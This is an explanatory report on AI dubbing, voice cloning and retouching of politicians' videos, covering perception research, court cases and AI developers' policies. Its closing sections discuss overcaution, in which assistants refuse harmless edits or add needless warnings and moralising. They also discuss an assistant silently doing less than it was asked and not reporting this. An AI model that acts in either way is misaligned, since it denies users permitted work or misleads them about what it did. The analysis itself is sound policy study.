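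A dub can also lose hedges such as "perhaps" because it has to fit the time the speaker took, particularly if the lips are to match. If the translated sentence is longer than the original, the software can speak faster or shorten the text, and hedges are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them.

Quality also varies between languages. Bhashini learns partly from recordings and translations that volunteers contribute, and Rizwan named a shortage of this data as one of its main problems. In December 2023 the project had 1,399 contributions to its collection of recorded sentences and 1,014 to its collection of translated text. The system may have improved a good deal since then. But nobody can correct a sentence in a live dub before the audience hears it, and DT Next's *AI-enabled sign language interpretation, live dubbing of PM's speech* (2026) reports that Modi's speech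 at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 went out live in 11 languages.

A dub can also translate every word correctly and still change the emotion. Milei's Davos speech attracted attention partly because of its fiery delivery. Voice-cloning software sets how angry each English phrase sounds, using the original as a guide, so viewers who judge a leader's resolve from the dub are judging the software's output as well as the leader's delivery.

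The all-English track of the Zelenskyy interview also hides his choice of language, which was part of his message. Fridman wanted to talk in Russian, which both men speak fluently, but Zelenskyy refused to do the whole interview in it. He said that Russia had carried out 73 missile attacks that day, and that the people attacking his country spoke Russian. He later switched briefly to Russian to rebut the claim that Ukraine bans the language, and remarked, "I'm speaking Russian now". Viewers of the all-English track hear that sentence in English, so they miss the proof he was offering even though the translation is accurate.

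In older dubbing, viewers could see that the voice had been replaced because the lips didn't match. HeyGen wrote on X that people "hate watching non-lip-synced dubbed videos", and it is probably right that the mismatch is distracting. But the mismatch also discloses the dubbing without viewers having to read a label, and it stays with the video when people copy it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described the "surreal experience" of watching himself give a speech in perfect Chinese, which he doesn't speak, with lip movements that matched exactly. He knew it was false because he was the speaker, an advantage a Chinese viewer would not have had.

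### How listeners judge a fluent speaker

The remarks Adams heard in the street and the comment Bakshi quoted are evidence that some people mistake a dub for real speech. They do not show how many, because both men were repeating stories that suited them.

A fluent dub might also change how believable a speaker seems. The psychologists Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar found in 2010 that American listeners rated trivia statements as slightly less likely to be true when the reader had a foreign accent. The listeners knew that the experimenters had supplied the statements, so the accent should have made no difference. Some later studies found no such effect, and trivia read by strangers is a poor guide to how people judge a politician they already like or dislike. If the effect is real, a dub that removes an accent could make a politician a little more believable for reasons unrelated to the message.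 It could equally remove an unfair disadvantage, which is a point in favour of dubbing, but neither possibility justifies hiding the dub.

A resident who thinks the mayor speaks Spanish may come to office hours expecting to discuss a housing problem without an interpreter, or assume that the mayor reads the local Spanish newspaper and understands what people say at neighbourhood meetings. These are reasonable inferences from a fluent speech and they could affect a vote, so the impression of fluency can be a material change even if the translation is perfect.

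### Automatic dubbing on YouTube and Meta's platforms

A mayor's office can now dub a speech without hiring a specialist company, because video platforms offer their own tools. In December 2024 YouTube extended automatic dubbing to hundreds of thousands of channels. It labeled the results "auto-dubbed" and let viewers switch back to the original sound. Creators could listen to each dub and delete it, or choose to review dubs before they appeared. In August 2025 Meta introduced a similar tool for Facebook and Instagram reels, at first between English and Spanish, that imitated creators' own voices and could match their lip movements to the translation. Viewers saw a notice that Meta AI had translated the reel, and creators could choose to approve translations first.

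These notices would have corrected the mistake that Adams's listeners made, provided that people saw them. But while YouTube labels a dub of the mayor's speech that it makes itself, its policy wouldn't require the mayor's office to disclose a dub made in his cloned voice with other software. Viewers could draw the same false conclusion from either video.

The review step is of limited use because a mayor who speaks no Spanish can confirm only that the preview sounds like the mayor. The office could ask a second translator to translate the dub back into English without seeing the original. If "we hope to build" comes back as "we will build", the office has found an error. But *esperamos construir* might well come back as "we hope to build", and the office would miss that some viewers will hear "we expect to". A bilingual colleague who knows what the mayor is prepared to promise is a better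 check, at least for the few sentences that contain numbers, dates or commitments.

### Ways to translate without implying fluency

Subtitles are the safest option for video. Viewers hear the mayor's real voice, with its pauses and hedges, and anyone who knows both languages can spot a mistake. But subtitles don't work for phone calls, and they exclude people who can't read well or can't see the screen. Matthew Wright, a security researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, asked VICE why political leaders should be accessible only to people who can read. He considered the Tiwari technique potentially positive "as long as there is disclosure".

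An interpreter's voice reaches those people too, and nobody credits the politician with the interpreter's fluency because the voice plainly belongs to somebody else. Broadcasters often leave the original faintly audible underneath, but listeners still lose some of the speaker's personality. Fridman complained that his interpreter added a delay of two or three seconds, translated "partially and poorly", and kept him from feeling Zelenskyy's humour and anger. Much of that came from interpreting a fast conversation live, and an office translating a recorded speech has time to do better. The voice could also be synthetic, as long as it doesn't imitate the mayor. New York could have sent its Mandarin calls this way and given people the same information about jobs.

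Offering several versions also helps. The World Economic Forum's *Special Address by Javier Milei, President of Argentina* (2025) lets people choose between the original sound, audio in other languages and, for some languages, subtitles. People who see these options can tell that the English track is a translation.

If the office still wants to use the mayor's own voice, it can open with a spoken notice in the listener's language. A small "AI-translated" label under a video is easy to miss, and a phone call can't show one. A sentence such as "I don't speak Spanish, so a computer is translating my words" takes about five seconds and corrects the false belief that the mayor speaks Spanish. Someone can still cut the notice from a clip, so it helps to keep subtitles or a caption in the picture too. Adams's improvised notice about not speaking Mandarin would have been enough if he had put it in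 the calls.

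## Do flattering changes to face, voice and delivery mislead?

A dub can make the mayor seem fluent in a language the mayor doesn't speak. In an English video, smoother skin, a steadier voice and fewer pauses can make the mayor seem younger, healthier or more certain. Most rules exempt such edits as cosmetic. That is sensible if voters learn nothing important from a politician's face and delivery. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption.

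### Faces

For *What is beautiful is still good* (2024), Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues ran portraits of 462 people through the beauty filter of a popular selfie app. They then asked 2,748 adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to each rate five filtered faces and five originals. The raters did not know that some faces were filtered, and none saw the same person both ways.

The table's average scores for attractiveness come from the paper. The other averages were calculated from its regression results, using the fact that a fitted line passes through the averages. Rounding could make these off by a tenth of a point.

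| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Original faces | Filtered faces |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Happy | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Sociable | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Intelligent | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Trustworthy | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The filter made people look much more attractive but increased strangers' trust in them only a little. Faces that raters already found attractive were not reliably rated as more intelligent or trustworthy after filtering. The filter also widened men's lead over women in rated intelligence, so a woman running for mayor might benefit less from it than a man would.

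These were gut reactions to strangers, whereas residents usually know at least the mayor's party. The filter also reshaped eyes, noses, chins and lips, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing the skin.

It is hard to say whether the filter deceived anyone about trustworthiness, since a stranger's face has no correct trustworthiness score, but age can be checked. Filtered faces looked 5.9 years younger on average, and 11 years younger if the person was between 39 and 55. Someone who takes a 55-year-old mayor for 44 has a false belief, even if the mayor's staff only wanted to remove some shadows.

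Ordinary retouching may have less effect on viewers than a beauty filter. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) ran a hiring simulation with 570 American adults. Participants who had seen very attractive AI-generated faces then rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, but those who had seen retouched photographs did not. This is some evidence that retouching the mayor's photographs would not make rivals look worse by comparison, though the participants were choosing a customer service worker.

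### Voices and sound quality

Klofstad, Anderson and Peters (2012), in *Sounds like a winner*, recorded men and women saying "I urge you to vote for me this November" and edited each recording into a higher-pitched and a lower-pitched version. At the University of Miami, 83 people chose between versions of the women's voices, and at Duke University, 89 chose between versions of the men's, according to Duke's *Voters favor deep-voiced politicians* (2012). They tended to vote for the lower voice.

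*Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders* (Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki, 2015), a larger follow-up with 803 American adults, gives a clearer estimate of the effect's size. Participants chose the lower male voice about 60% of the time. Men chose the lower female voice 67% of the time, and women chose it 76% of the time. Participants also thought the lower voices sounded stronger, more competent and older.

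These are large shifts, but the participants had no other information, and they compared a lowered voice with a raised one, about as far apart as middle C and the A below it. An editor who lowered the mayor's voice from its natural pitch by the same step would create only half that difference in pitch. The preference also isn't entirely consistent. In *Preference for Leaders with Masculine Voices* (Anderson and Klofstad, 2012), which used elections for posts that women typically hold, women showed no preference between the male voices.

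Even removing background noise can change what people think of a speaker. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, participants rated candidates as more hireable when the sound and picture were good than when they were poor. The average ratings were 6.91 and 6.33, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44). The bias also appeared in a version of the experiment that explicitly warned participants about it. So the hum in the mayor's recording may have made the mayor seem less capable, and filtering it out may improve listeners' opinion of the mayor.

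That doesn't make the filter deceptive. The hum came from a cable, and a listener who thought less of the mayor because of it made a mistake that the edit corrects. So an experiment in which an edit improves people's impressions can't show that the edit misleads unless we also know which impression was closer to the truth.

### From impressions to votes

There is decent evidence that looks matter in real elections. A review for IZA World of Labor concludes that good-looking candidates win more votes around the world, and that appearance may matter most to uninformed voters. *Beauty in Politics* (Berggren, Jordahl and Poutvaara, 2025) describes looks as a shortcut for people without detailed information. Voters in a town often know little about the candidates for mayor, so the effect could be stronger there than in a presidential race.

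For voices, the evidence from real elections is more mixed. Klofstad found that candidates with lower voices won a larger share of the vote in the 2012 US House elections, but only against male opponents, after allowing for spending and incumbency. Against women, candidates with higher voices did better, according to Scientific American's *Deep Voice Gives Politicians Electoral Boost*. A press officer who deepened the mayor's voice could therefore lose votes if the mayor's opponent were a woman. Florida Atlantic University's *Voice Pitch Sways Voters, Doesn't Result in Better Leaders* reports that voters who prefer a deep voice do not get better leadership.

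All of this concerns candidates' real faces and voices, but an experiment by Kevin Munger and Valerie Li comes closer to edited recordings. Dolan (2025) reports in *TikTok "edits" can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests* that they showed popular fan-made videos to American adults in June 2024, with a final sample of 2,303. The videos set real footage of politicians to dramatic music and added filters and effects to make them look attractive or intimidating. All four videos of Donald Trump and Joe Biden raised ratings of the men's attractiveness. Trump's two also made people like him slightly more, by 2.2 and 3.1 points on a 100-point scale. Biden's two did not make people like him more, although one produced the biggest gain in attractiveness, about 0.35 points out of five.

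So a politician can look better without becoming more popular. Trump's gains could also have come from the music or the cutting, and Munger and Li measured favourability rather than votes. None of these studies compared votes for the same candidate's face with and without retouching. Retouching plausibly wins a few votes in some races, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

### Memories of the event

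*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think that a misleading video could affect even residents who were at the housing meeting and saw the real thing. In the study, 200 people looked at 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw a second set labelled as AI-enhanced. A quarter of the participants saw the originals again. The others saw versions in which AI had edited half the pictures, turned the pictures into short videos, or done both. Everyone then answered questions about the photographs they had seen first.

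People who saw the originals twice got 18.9% of the details in question wrong, compared with 31.4% for those who saw edited pictures and 38.7% for those who saw videos made from the edited pictures. People who saw videos made from unedited pictures got 23.7% wrong, which was not a statistically significant increase over the 18.9% for the originals.

The "AI-enhanced" label did not protect everyone, but all four groups saw it, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little or not at all. A more important limit is that the edits changed what the pictures showed, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression, and none of them tested smoother skin. The results are a good reason to worry about the enlarged crowd, and about turning a frown into a smile, which an editor might well consider cosmetic.

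### What make-up and lighting already do

Gulati and colleagues also review older research on make-up, which evens out the skin and increases the contrast between the features and the rest of the face. Raters consistently found faces more attractive with make-up. Some small studies found that it also made women seem more competent or professional, while others found no difference.

A mayor can therefore get part of the filter's benefit from powder and a decent lamp, and no election law requires a label for either. An edit that does only what powder would have done leaves viewers with the same belief about the mayor's skin, so editing out pores and shine seems no more misleading than wearing powder. People who want a recording to show what the audience in the hall saw will still object, since that audience would have seen the powder but not the edit, though this difference matters little.

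The comparison with make-up fails once software does more than a make-up artist could. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-generated headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. Software can also steady a voice or shorten a pause, which make-up can't. An edit can still mislead even if the person could have achieved the same look honestly. For example, a good night's sleep would have removed the bags under a mayor's eyes, but removing them with software makes a tired mayor look rested.

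### Why age, health and fluency are different

Unlike pores, a candidate's age and health may indicate whether they can run a town for four years, and voters act on them. In another experiment in the 2015 paper, Klofstad and colleagues asked 800 people to vote in imaginary elections, telling them only the candidates' age and sex. Candidates aged 40 and 50 did best, and 70-year-olds lost to every younger age group. Each pairing had only about nine voters, but the overall pattern was strong.

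Fluency has also mattered in a real election. Joe Biden's halting performance in a live debate in June 2024 led many Democrats to doubt that he could serve another term, and he withdrew from the race less than a month later. Editing the stumbles out of a recording of the same answers would have hidden what raised those doubts.

Health is the most serious of these because voters have few other ways to learn about it. A filter that makes the mayor look younger does limited damage, since anyone can look up the mayor's date of birth. But medical records are private and a mayor's doctor won't talk to the local paper, so voters may have only what they see and hear at public appearances.

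One objection is that people read these signs badly. In *Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter*, listeners heard people read aloud and judged those who stutter to be more anxious, less likeable and lower in cognitive ability. But a stutter is not a sign of low intelligence. If an editor removes the mayor's stutter, residents may form a false belief about the mayor's speech but a fairer one about the mayor's mind. It seems harsh to call that edit deception when leaving the stutter in would expose the mayor to listeners' prejudice.

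This objection is strong for a stutter or an accent, which don't reflect ability. It is weaker when a person's speech has changed, as when a mayor who used to speak easily now searches for words. The cause could be harmless, but residents are entitled to wonder about it. A mayor who finds speaking hard can also get help openly, as Jennifer Wexton did with her cloned voice.

Politicians also have some right to medical privacy, which they can protect without misleading anyone. A mayor can decline to discuss a diagnosis, or send out a written statement instead of a video, and residents simply won't know about the condition. But if the mayor releases a video edited to make a shaking hand look steady, it gives residents false information about the mayor's health.

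### A tremor, a long pause and a tired face

Suppose the mayor's hand shakes while holding the notes. The cause might be nerves, a cold hall, too much coffee or Parkinson's disease. The staff know which it is, but residents can't tell from one video. If the cold caused the shaking, residents lose nothing when it is edited out. If the mayor's hand shakes at every appearance, the edit hides a lasting fact about the mayor. Staff who know of an illness should leave the tremor in or crop the shot to the face, which omits the hand without showing anything false. A tremor in the voice needs more care, because a generative speech tool asked only to remove noise could rebuild a shaky voice as a steady one.

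Whether cutting a pause misleads viewers depends on what came before it. If the mayor stops for eight seconds because a page of notes has fallen on the floor, the cut removes only the sound of rustling paper. If a resident has just asked whether rents will rise, the pause is part of the answer. The effect of these cuts can also accumulate. Removing one pause from one speech will mislead hardly anybody about the mayor's health. But if the office runs every video through the same software for two years, while the mayor begins to lose words in the middle of sentences, the edits will hide the decline from residents. Each edit would still pass a test applied to one clip at a time.

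Whether editing out a mayor's visible fatigue misleads people depends on whether the mayor looked tired in person. Ceiling lights throw shadows under the eyes, and a cheap phone can make a healthy face look grey. Correcting these effects brings the picture closer to what people in the hall saw. If the mayor looked exhausted in person, the same edit misleads people by taking the picture further from what the audience saw. The edited version should therefore be compared with how the mayor looked and sounded to somebody in the front row. The raw file is evidence of that, but it isn't always accurate.

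Even real exhaustion rarely matters much, because most people look tired at the end of an evening meeting and few voters would change their minds over it. It does matter when a mayor who has just come back from hospital posts the video to show a full recovery.

### The Indonesian cases

Indonesia's Constitutional Court has considered flattering portraits twice and reached different conclusions. In April 2019 Evi Apita Maya won the most votes in West Nusa Tenggara province and a seat in the Regional Representatives Council, the upper house of the legislature. Farouk Muhammad, a sitting member, finished 18,665 votes short of the last of the province's four seats. He claimed that Evi's attractiveness in her ballot photograph had influenced people, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *NTB DPD Candidate Questions Manipulated Photo on Ballot Paper* (2019).

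The election commission (KPU) summarised the case in *Resume Putusan Mahkamah Konstitusi Perkara Nomor 03-18/PHPU-DPD/XVII/2019*, which lists alleged changes to her chin, nose, eyes, skin colour and build. Farouk argued that people in remote areas, where she had hardly campaigned, had voted for her without knowing who she was. The commission replied that he had signed his approval of the ballot design and should have complained to the election supervisor.

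The court rejected Farouk's petition, which also included unrelated claims such as vote-buying. Justice Suhartoyo found no relationship between the enhanced photograph and voters' preferences, according to Indonesia Expat's *Court favours woman accused of photoshopping during election*. Evi had beaten Farouk by 95,245 votes, and because the ballot was secret, it is hard to see how he could have proved that the portrait won her that many. Under this approach, a candidate could retouch a photograph heavily and still be safe from such a challenge.

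In the second case, Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer acting as a voter, challenged the election law itself rather than an election result. On January 2, 2025, the court ruled that candidates must use "original and most recent" pictures of themselves that are not "excessively edited/manipulated with the assistance of artificial intelligence technology", according to its *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023*. This time it was enough that such pictures could influence voters. The court reasoned that they raise a candidate's "brand equity", as advertising does for a product, and that false information damages voters' ability to choose well.

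The ruling treats a candidate's flattering edits to their own image as a wrong done to voters, which most of the American laws do not. But the court did not explain how much editing is excessive, and because it mentioned only AI, the ruling may not cover a portrait reshaped by hand in Photoshop. Gugum had also asked the court to cover voices and to require at least a readable notice on manipulated material. The court left that to the legislature, so the ruling would not stop a candidate from removing a tremor from a speech.

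Requiring a recent picture is a good idea, but rules on AI tend to omit it. An untouched photograph from 11 years ago makes a middle-aged candidate look younger by about as much as the beauty filter did, and no detector or metadata check would flag it.

### Retouched bodies in advertising

Norway has a much more specific rule. Since July 2022, its Marketing Control Act has required a standard label on advertisements in which retouching or other manipulation has changed a person's body shape, size or skin. The rule covers both companies and the influencers they pay to advertise. It applies to commercial marketing, so it wouldn't normally cover a political campaign poster.

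If the Norwegian rule covered the mayor's video, it would probably require a label for the smoother skin but not for the missing pause. Voters need nearly the opposite. The rule makes sense for its purpose, which is to reduce the pressure on young people who compare themselves with impossible bodies. It makes no difference to them whether a particular model has a scar. But voters want to know about the person in the picture, so an election law modelled on Norway's would have to ignore most changes to skin and instead cover edits that hide signs of illness.

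### Flattering one candidate and mocking another

Professional rules such as the American consultants' framework are stricter about making an opponent look worse than about making one's own candidate look better.

There are good reasons to treat flattering edits of oneself differently from unflattering edits of an opponent. An unflattering edit wrongs the opponent as well as the voter, because it harms the opponent without their consent. Voters also expect politicians to present themselves well and probably discount a flattering portrait somewhat, whereas they may assume a photographer happened to catch an opponent looking bad. Candidates also have to appear in public, where people will notice if a mayor who looks 44 in every video looks 55 in person. Alvero and colleagues found that retouched photographs did not lower the ratings of other people, which suggests that a candidate's flattering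 edits do little harm to rivals.

Because an election is a choice between people, a voter who wrongly thinks the mayor is well may make the same mistake at the ballot box as one who wrongly thinks the challenger is ill. Flattering edits are also harder to catch, because there is no injured opponent to notice and complain. Public appearances are least likely to correct the picture when a candidate is seriously ill, because that candidate is likely to avoid live events and rely on recordings.

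Edits that attack a person can fairly be punished more heavily than edits that flatter, because they injure that person as well as misinforming voters, but this doesn't justify a looser test for whether a flattering edit misleads. One practical check is to imagine the edit in reverse. If the mayor's staff would demand a label on a rival's video that added a tremor to the mayor's hand, they have little ground for removing a real tremor without one. The check wrongly flags some trivial edits. The staff would also be angry if a rival gave the mayor a pimple, but they would be objecting to the insult, and a voter who believed in the pimple would be no worse informed about who should be mayor.

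## What AI assistants are now told to do with such requests

Developers have written a great deal about what their AI assistants should tell users, but much less about what the assistants should help users show to other people. For example, a press officer might ask an assistant to edit a video so that the mayor's shaking hand looks steady. When the press officer posts the video, the office, not the assistant, shows residents the steady hand.

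### Whose statement an edited video is

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people live by, ruling out even white lies such as pretending to like a gift. But the standard covers only what Claude sincerely asserts. Claude can write a one-sided persuasive essay for a user without lying, because both know that the essay does not express Claude's own view. The constitution deals separately with whether Claude should help a user deceive somebody else, under avoiding harm.

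An edited speech is like the essay in this respect. When Claude runs the software that changes "hope to" to "will", the press officer knows exactly what has changed. The residents who may end up with a false belief are not talking to Claude.

That doesn't make the edit acceptable. Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should not produce deceptive "artifacts" or help others produce them. The factors they list for Claude to weigh include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether anyone consented and how directly Claude causes it. Harm that happens through someone else's free choice generally counts for less. In their example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The rewritten pledge falls somewhere between the two, because the office chooses whether to publish, but Claude hands over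 a recording that is already false and only has to be posted.

The same document defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Anthropic wrote this for Claude's own conduct, but it is also a useful test for edits because it depends on the audience's consent rather than the mayor's, and the enlarged crowd would fail it.

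OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets a broader rule that by default an assistant "should not mislead the user, developer, or third parties". Residents are third parties, so the default seems to protect them. However, a user can override it with explicit instructions. It is unclear whether "change 'hope to' to 'will'" is an explicit instruction to mislead residents, since the press officer asked for a different word and never mentioned them. The *Model Spec* also says that the model should follow developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", and warns that using its output to mislead others may break OpenAI's usage policies. In practice, preventing deception therefore depends heavily on those rules for users.

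That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities, and none concerns lying or political content. However, both revisions also included small edits that OpenAI did not list.

An assistant that judges these requests by their potential harm can remove a hum from a recording without objecting. The drawback is that the harm from one misleading clip of a small-town mayor is slight and spread over thousands of people, so the assistant may give more weight to the user asking for the edit. As a partial remedy, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. If 1,000 press offices asked for a bigger crowd in a video of a real meeting,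 a few might want a joke or a mock-up, but most would want viewers to believe the crowd was real.

### What the companies forbid users to do

Usage policies bind the people who use an assistant, and a company can suspend the accounts of people who break them. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy* with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026. The details on campaigning come from OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions*.

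| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a real person | No impersonation to "mislead audiences about its origin" | No use of a likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" |
| Deceiving the public | No "deceptive or misleading information" about people or events | No "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" |
| Elections | No misleading information about candidates; no content that falsely appears to come from one | No campaign messages at scale; no "deceptive synthetic media" |
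| Automated calls | None to voters at scale that "conceal their artificial origin" | No campaign robocalls |
| Enhancing genuine recordings | No specific rule | No specific rule |

OpenAI's rule on likenesses does not apply if the mayor consents, but its ban on deceit has no exception for consent. A press officer could therefore still break OpenAI's rules by enlarging the crowd with the mayor's approval.

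Anthropic gives "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic" as an example of content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official. Read literally, this clause does not cover the Spanish dub, which does come from the mayor's office. The ban on misleading political information is more useful here because it applies to information about any candidate, including flattering information that candidates spread about themselves. But Anthropic sets no threshold for how misleading an edit has to be. The European Commission and YouTube both list minor edits that need no disclosure. Someone applying Anthropic's policy to smoother skin has no such list and has to decide whether the change is too trivial to matter.

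The rule on automated calls is the closest match to a real case in this area. If a city made calls like Eric Adams's with Claude's help today and didn't mention AI, the calls would probably break the rule, even if they advertised concerts, because the rule does not specify what a call must be about. But the rule appears under a heading about democratic processes, so a city could argue that it does not cover calls about job fairs.

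OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning depend more on how much content a campaign produces than on whether it is true. OpenAI lets campaigns use its tools for accessibility and for remarks "that will be delivered by a person". A candidate could ask ChatGPT to draft "we will build 500 homes" and then say it on camera. A campaign that used the tools to adapt one accurate video into dozens of advertisements would break the rules without misleading anyone, while one that retouched a single portrait probably wouldn't break them. Because the restrictions cover advocacy for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, they may not apply to a housing update from the mayor's office until the mayor runs again.

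A Spanish dub raises a further problem because it is meant for one demographic group, and OpenAI bans content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular group. OpenAI does allow political content for a broad audience if it doesn't exploit a group's characteristics to manipulate people, and a faithful translation only gives Spanish speakers what English speakers already have. A campaign would come closer to breaking the rule if it cloned the mayor's voice to make Spanish speakers think of the mayor as one of them.

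A rule that relies on consent alone can block harmless edits and still allow deceptive ones. An older OpenAI page, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), told people not to edit pictures of "any real individual without their explicit consent". Read literally, this rule would bar the mayor's office from brightening a wide shot of the hall without asking every resident in it. If the mayor and the residents all agreed, the rule would not stop the office from adding 300 imaginary people. The current policy avoids the first problem because its test is whether the use could confuse people about authenticity.

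### How image, video and voice tools check consent

OpenAI built a more elaborate check into Sora, its video generator. *Creating with Sora safely* describes a feature that let people register their appearance and voice as a "character", decide who could use it and withdraw access at any time. OpenAI also took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not registered. People who uploaded pictures of someone else had to attest that the person had agreed, and every video carried C2PA metadata. OpenAI published the note on March 23, 2026, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

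Registration suits a politician with a large staff. A mayor, for example, decides who may use the likeness, rather than an aide, and can end a press officer's permission when they leave. Registration also gives a stronger right to withdraw than the NO FAKES bill does, though withdrawing can't remove copies that people have already made of a video. An attestation is much weaker than registration because a stranger can make a false one. For its most faithful clones, ElevenLabs has customers read a text aloud, a check that is harder to cheat.

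A mayor who passes all of these checks can still use the clone to rewrite Tuesday's pledge.

### Tests with election requests

Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports testing Claude with 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or about one mistake in 600. Including legitimate requests was sensible, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

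The results are less informative about edits to recordings. Anthropic's examples are requests to generate misinformation, campaign content and civic resources, which most people could easily sort into harmful and legitimate. Cutting the mayor's pause is harder to classify because careful people disagree about it. A model could handle all 600 prompts correctly and still cut the pause without comment, or refuse to remove the hum because the video shows a politician.

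Refusals do not always come from the model. OpenAI (2025) tested the whole "safety stack" of its 4o image generator, using prompts from outside testers, automated attacks and real-world scenarios. Anthropic also runs safeguards that can block an output in real time, and says a block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. A press officer whose request is refused may be unable to tell whether the model classified the edit as misleading or a famous face triggered a filter.

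### Six possible responses

An assistant should simply carry out most enhancement requests. Askell and colleagues count unnecessary warnings, moralising and needless questions as failures, and lecturing a user about deception when they ask to have hum removed would be all three. The only real risk is that the software also changes something else.

Because of that risk, a second response is to make the edit and tell the user what it changed. OpenAI wants its models to account for side effects that the request did not clearly imply. If a dubbing tool has thinned the mayor's face, a one-sentence note lets the office fix it and takes the user a few seconds to read. But the assistant has to know what the tool did, which may mean comparing the frames before and after. The assistant also tells only the press officer, so an officer who wants to mislead residents learns that the edit worked.

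In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the assistant to say that it can't read the label, and treats "it looks like ibuprofen" as a violation. But if the user asked for a sharper picture instead, a generative upscaler might produce a label that is legible but wrong. An assistant that must not guess what the label says should at least warn the user when its tools have added details that weren't legible in the original.

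A label or metadata can inform the audience too. Adding metadata has almost no downside for the user, so an assistant can do it routinely. A visible label is more intrusive because it changes how the video looks and may lose the mayor some trust and viewers. The assistant should usually suggest a label and explain where the law or a platform requires one. Anthropic forbids using its products to get around other platforms' rules, so its assistant should not help someone remove metadata to keep a platform from labeling a video.

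Sometimes a narrower edit gives the user nearly everything they wanted. For example, an assistant can remove every "um" but leave the long pause before the number of homes. The user gets a slightly less polished speech and may have to argue for the remaining edits. The assistant must say that it has done less than the user asked. If it left "hope to" in place without saying so, the office might post the video believing that it contained a firm promise.

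Asking what the video is for can help an assistant tell a parody from a press release. It also slows everyone down, annoys honest users and does little to stop dishonest ones, who can lie. OpenAI's rules on illicit behaviour say an assistant should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" as a way of deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI does encourage questions when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences. "Does the mayor speak Spanish?" is a good question because the answer determines whether the dub needs a notice. "Has the council approved the money?" is also useful because it helps a translator choose between "hope" and "expect". In an automated workflow, there may be nobody to answer.

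The last option is to decline. This keeps the assistant from making the misleading clip, but the user can often make it with other software in a few minutes. Refusing can also do harm. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay on OpenAI's image-generation launch in 2025, argues that people rarely consider the harm done by inaction, such as ideas that never materialise because a company feared the worst case. If a mayor who stutters can't get help with a video, that is also a harm of this kind. When an assistant declines, Askell and colleagues want it to be open about not helping, though it need not always give its reasons.

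### The mayor's six requests

The table below is this report's own analysis. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published verdicts on these edits. The analysis assumes that the phone video is the only recording of the meeting, the mayor is healthy and speaks no Spanish, and the office will post the result as a video of Tuesday's meeting. The "meaning" column uses the wider version of that view, which counts what viewers conclude about the mayor as well as about the words.

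| Request | Consent | Meaning | Disclosure | Factual records | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hum | Allow | Allow | Allow with a notice | Allow with a simple filter | Do it with a simple filter |
| Cut the hesitations | Allow | Allow unless a cut hides doubt | Allow with a notice | Object | Narrower edit: cut the "um"s, keep telling pauses and list the cuts |
| Smooth skin and tired eyes | Allow | Allow unless it hides something that matters | Allow with a notice | Object | Correct the light and shine, and say what changed |
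| Dub into Spanish | Allow | Allow if accurate and viewers know it is a dub | Allow with a notice | Object to presenting it as the recording | Do it with a spoken notice in Spanish, and flag "hope to" |
| "Hope to" becomes "will" | Allow | Object | Allow with a notice | Object | Decline, and offer a caption or a new statement |
| Enlarge the crowd | Allow | Object | Allow with a notice | Object | Decline, and offer a closer crop |

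The hum is the only easy row, provided that the assistant uses a simple filter and not a generative tool.

The views differ on whether to cut hesitations. AP's standard, which would keep every "um", seems too strict for a mayor's own channel, because few residents would change their opinion of the housing plan or the mayor because of an "um". An assistant can remove most of what made the speech tedious and still keep "I think" and the long pause before "500 homes", which may be signs of doubt. It should also give the office a list of the cuts and suggest posting the original with the edited version.

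It is unclear whether an assistant is better than the staff at judging which pauses matter. It has no stake in the mayor's re-election and, unlike residents, can analyse the raw recording. But it works for someone who does have a stake, and it may know nothing about local politics. It should therefore leave in any pause it is unsure about, because the office can easily cut the pause later, while residents can't restore one they never heard.

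The assistant doesn't know how the mayor's skin looked in the room, which is the most important fact here. It can safely start by correcting the colour and reducing the shine, because neither redraws the face. If the office still wants the bags under the eyes gone, the assistant can remove them and mention that the mayor will look more rested. Refusing would be silly when the video is of a healthy mayor giving a speech about housing.

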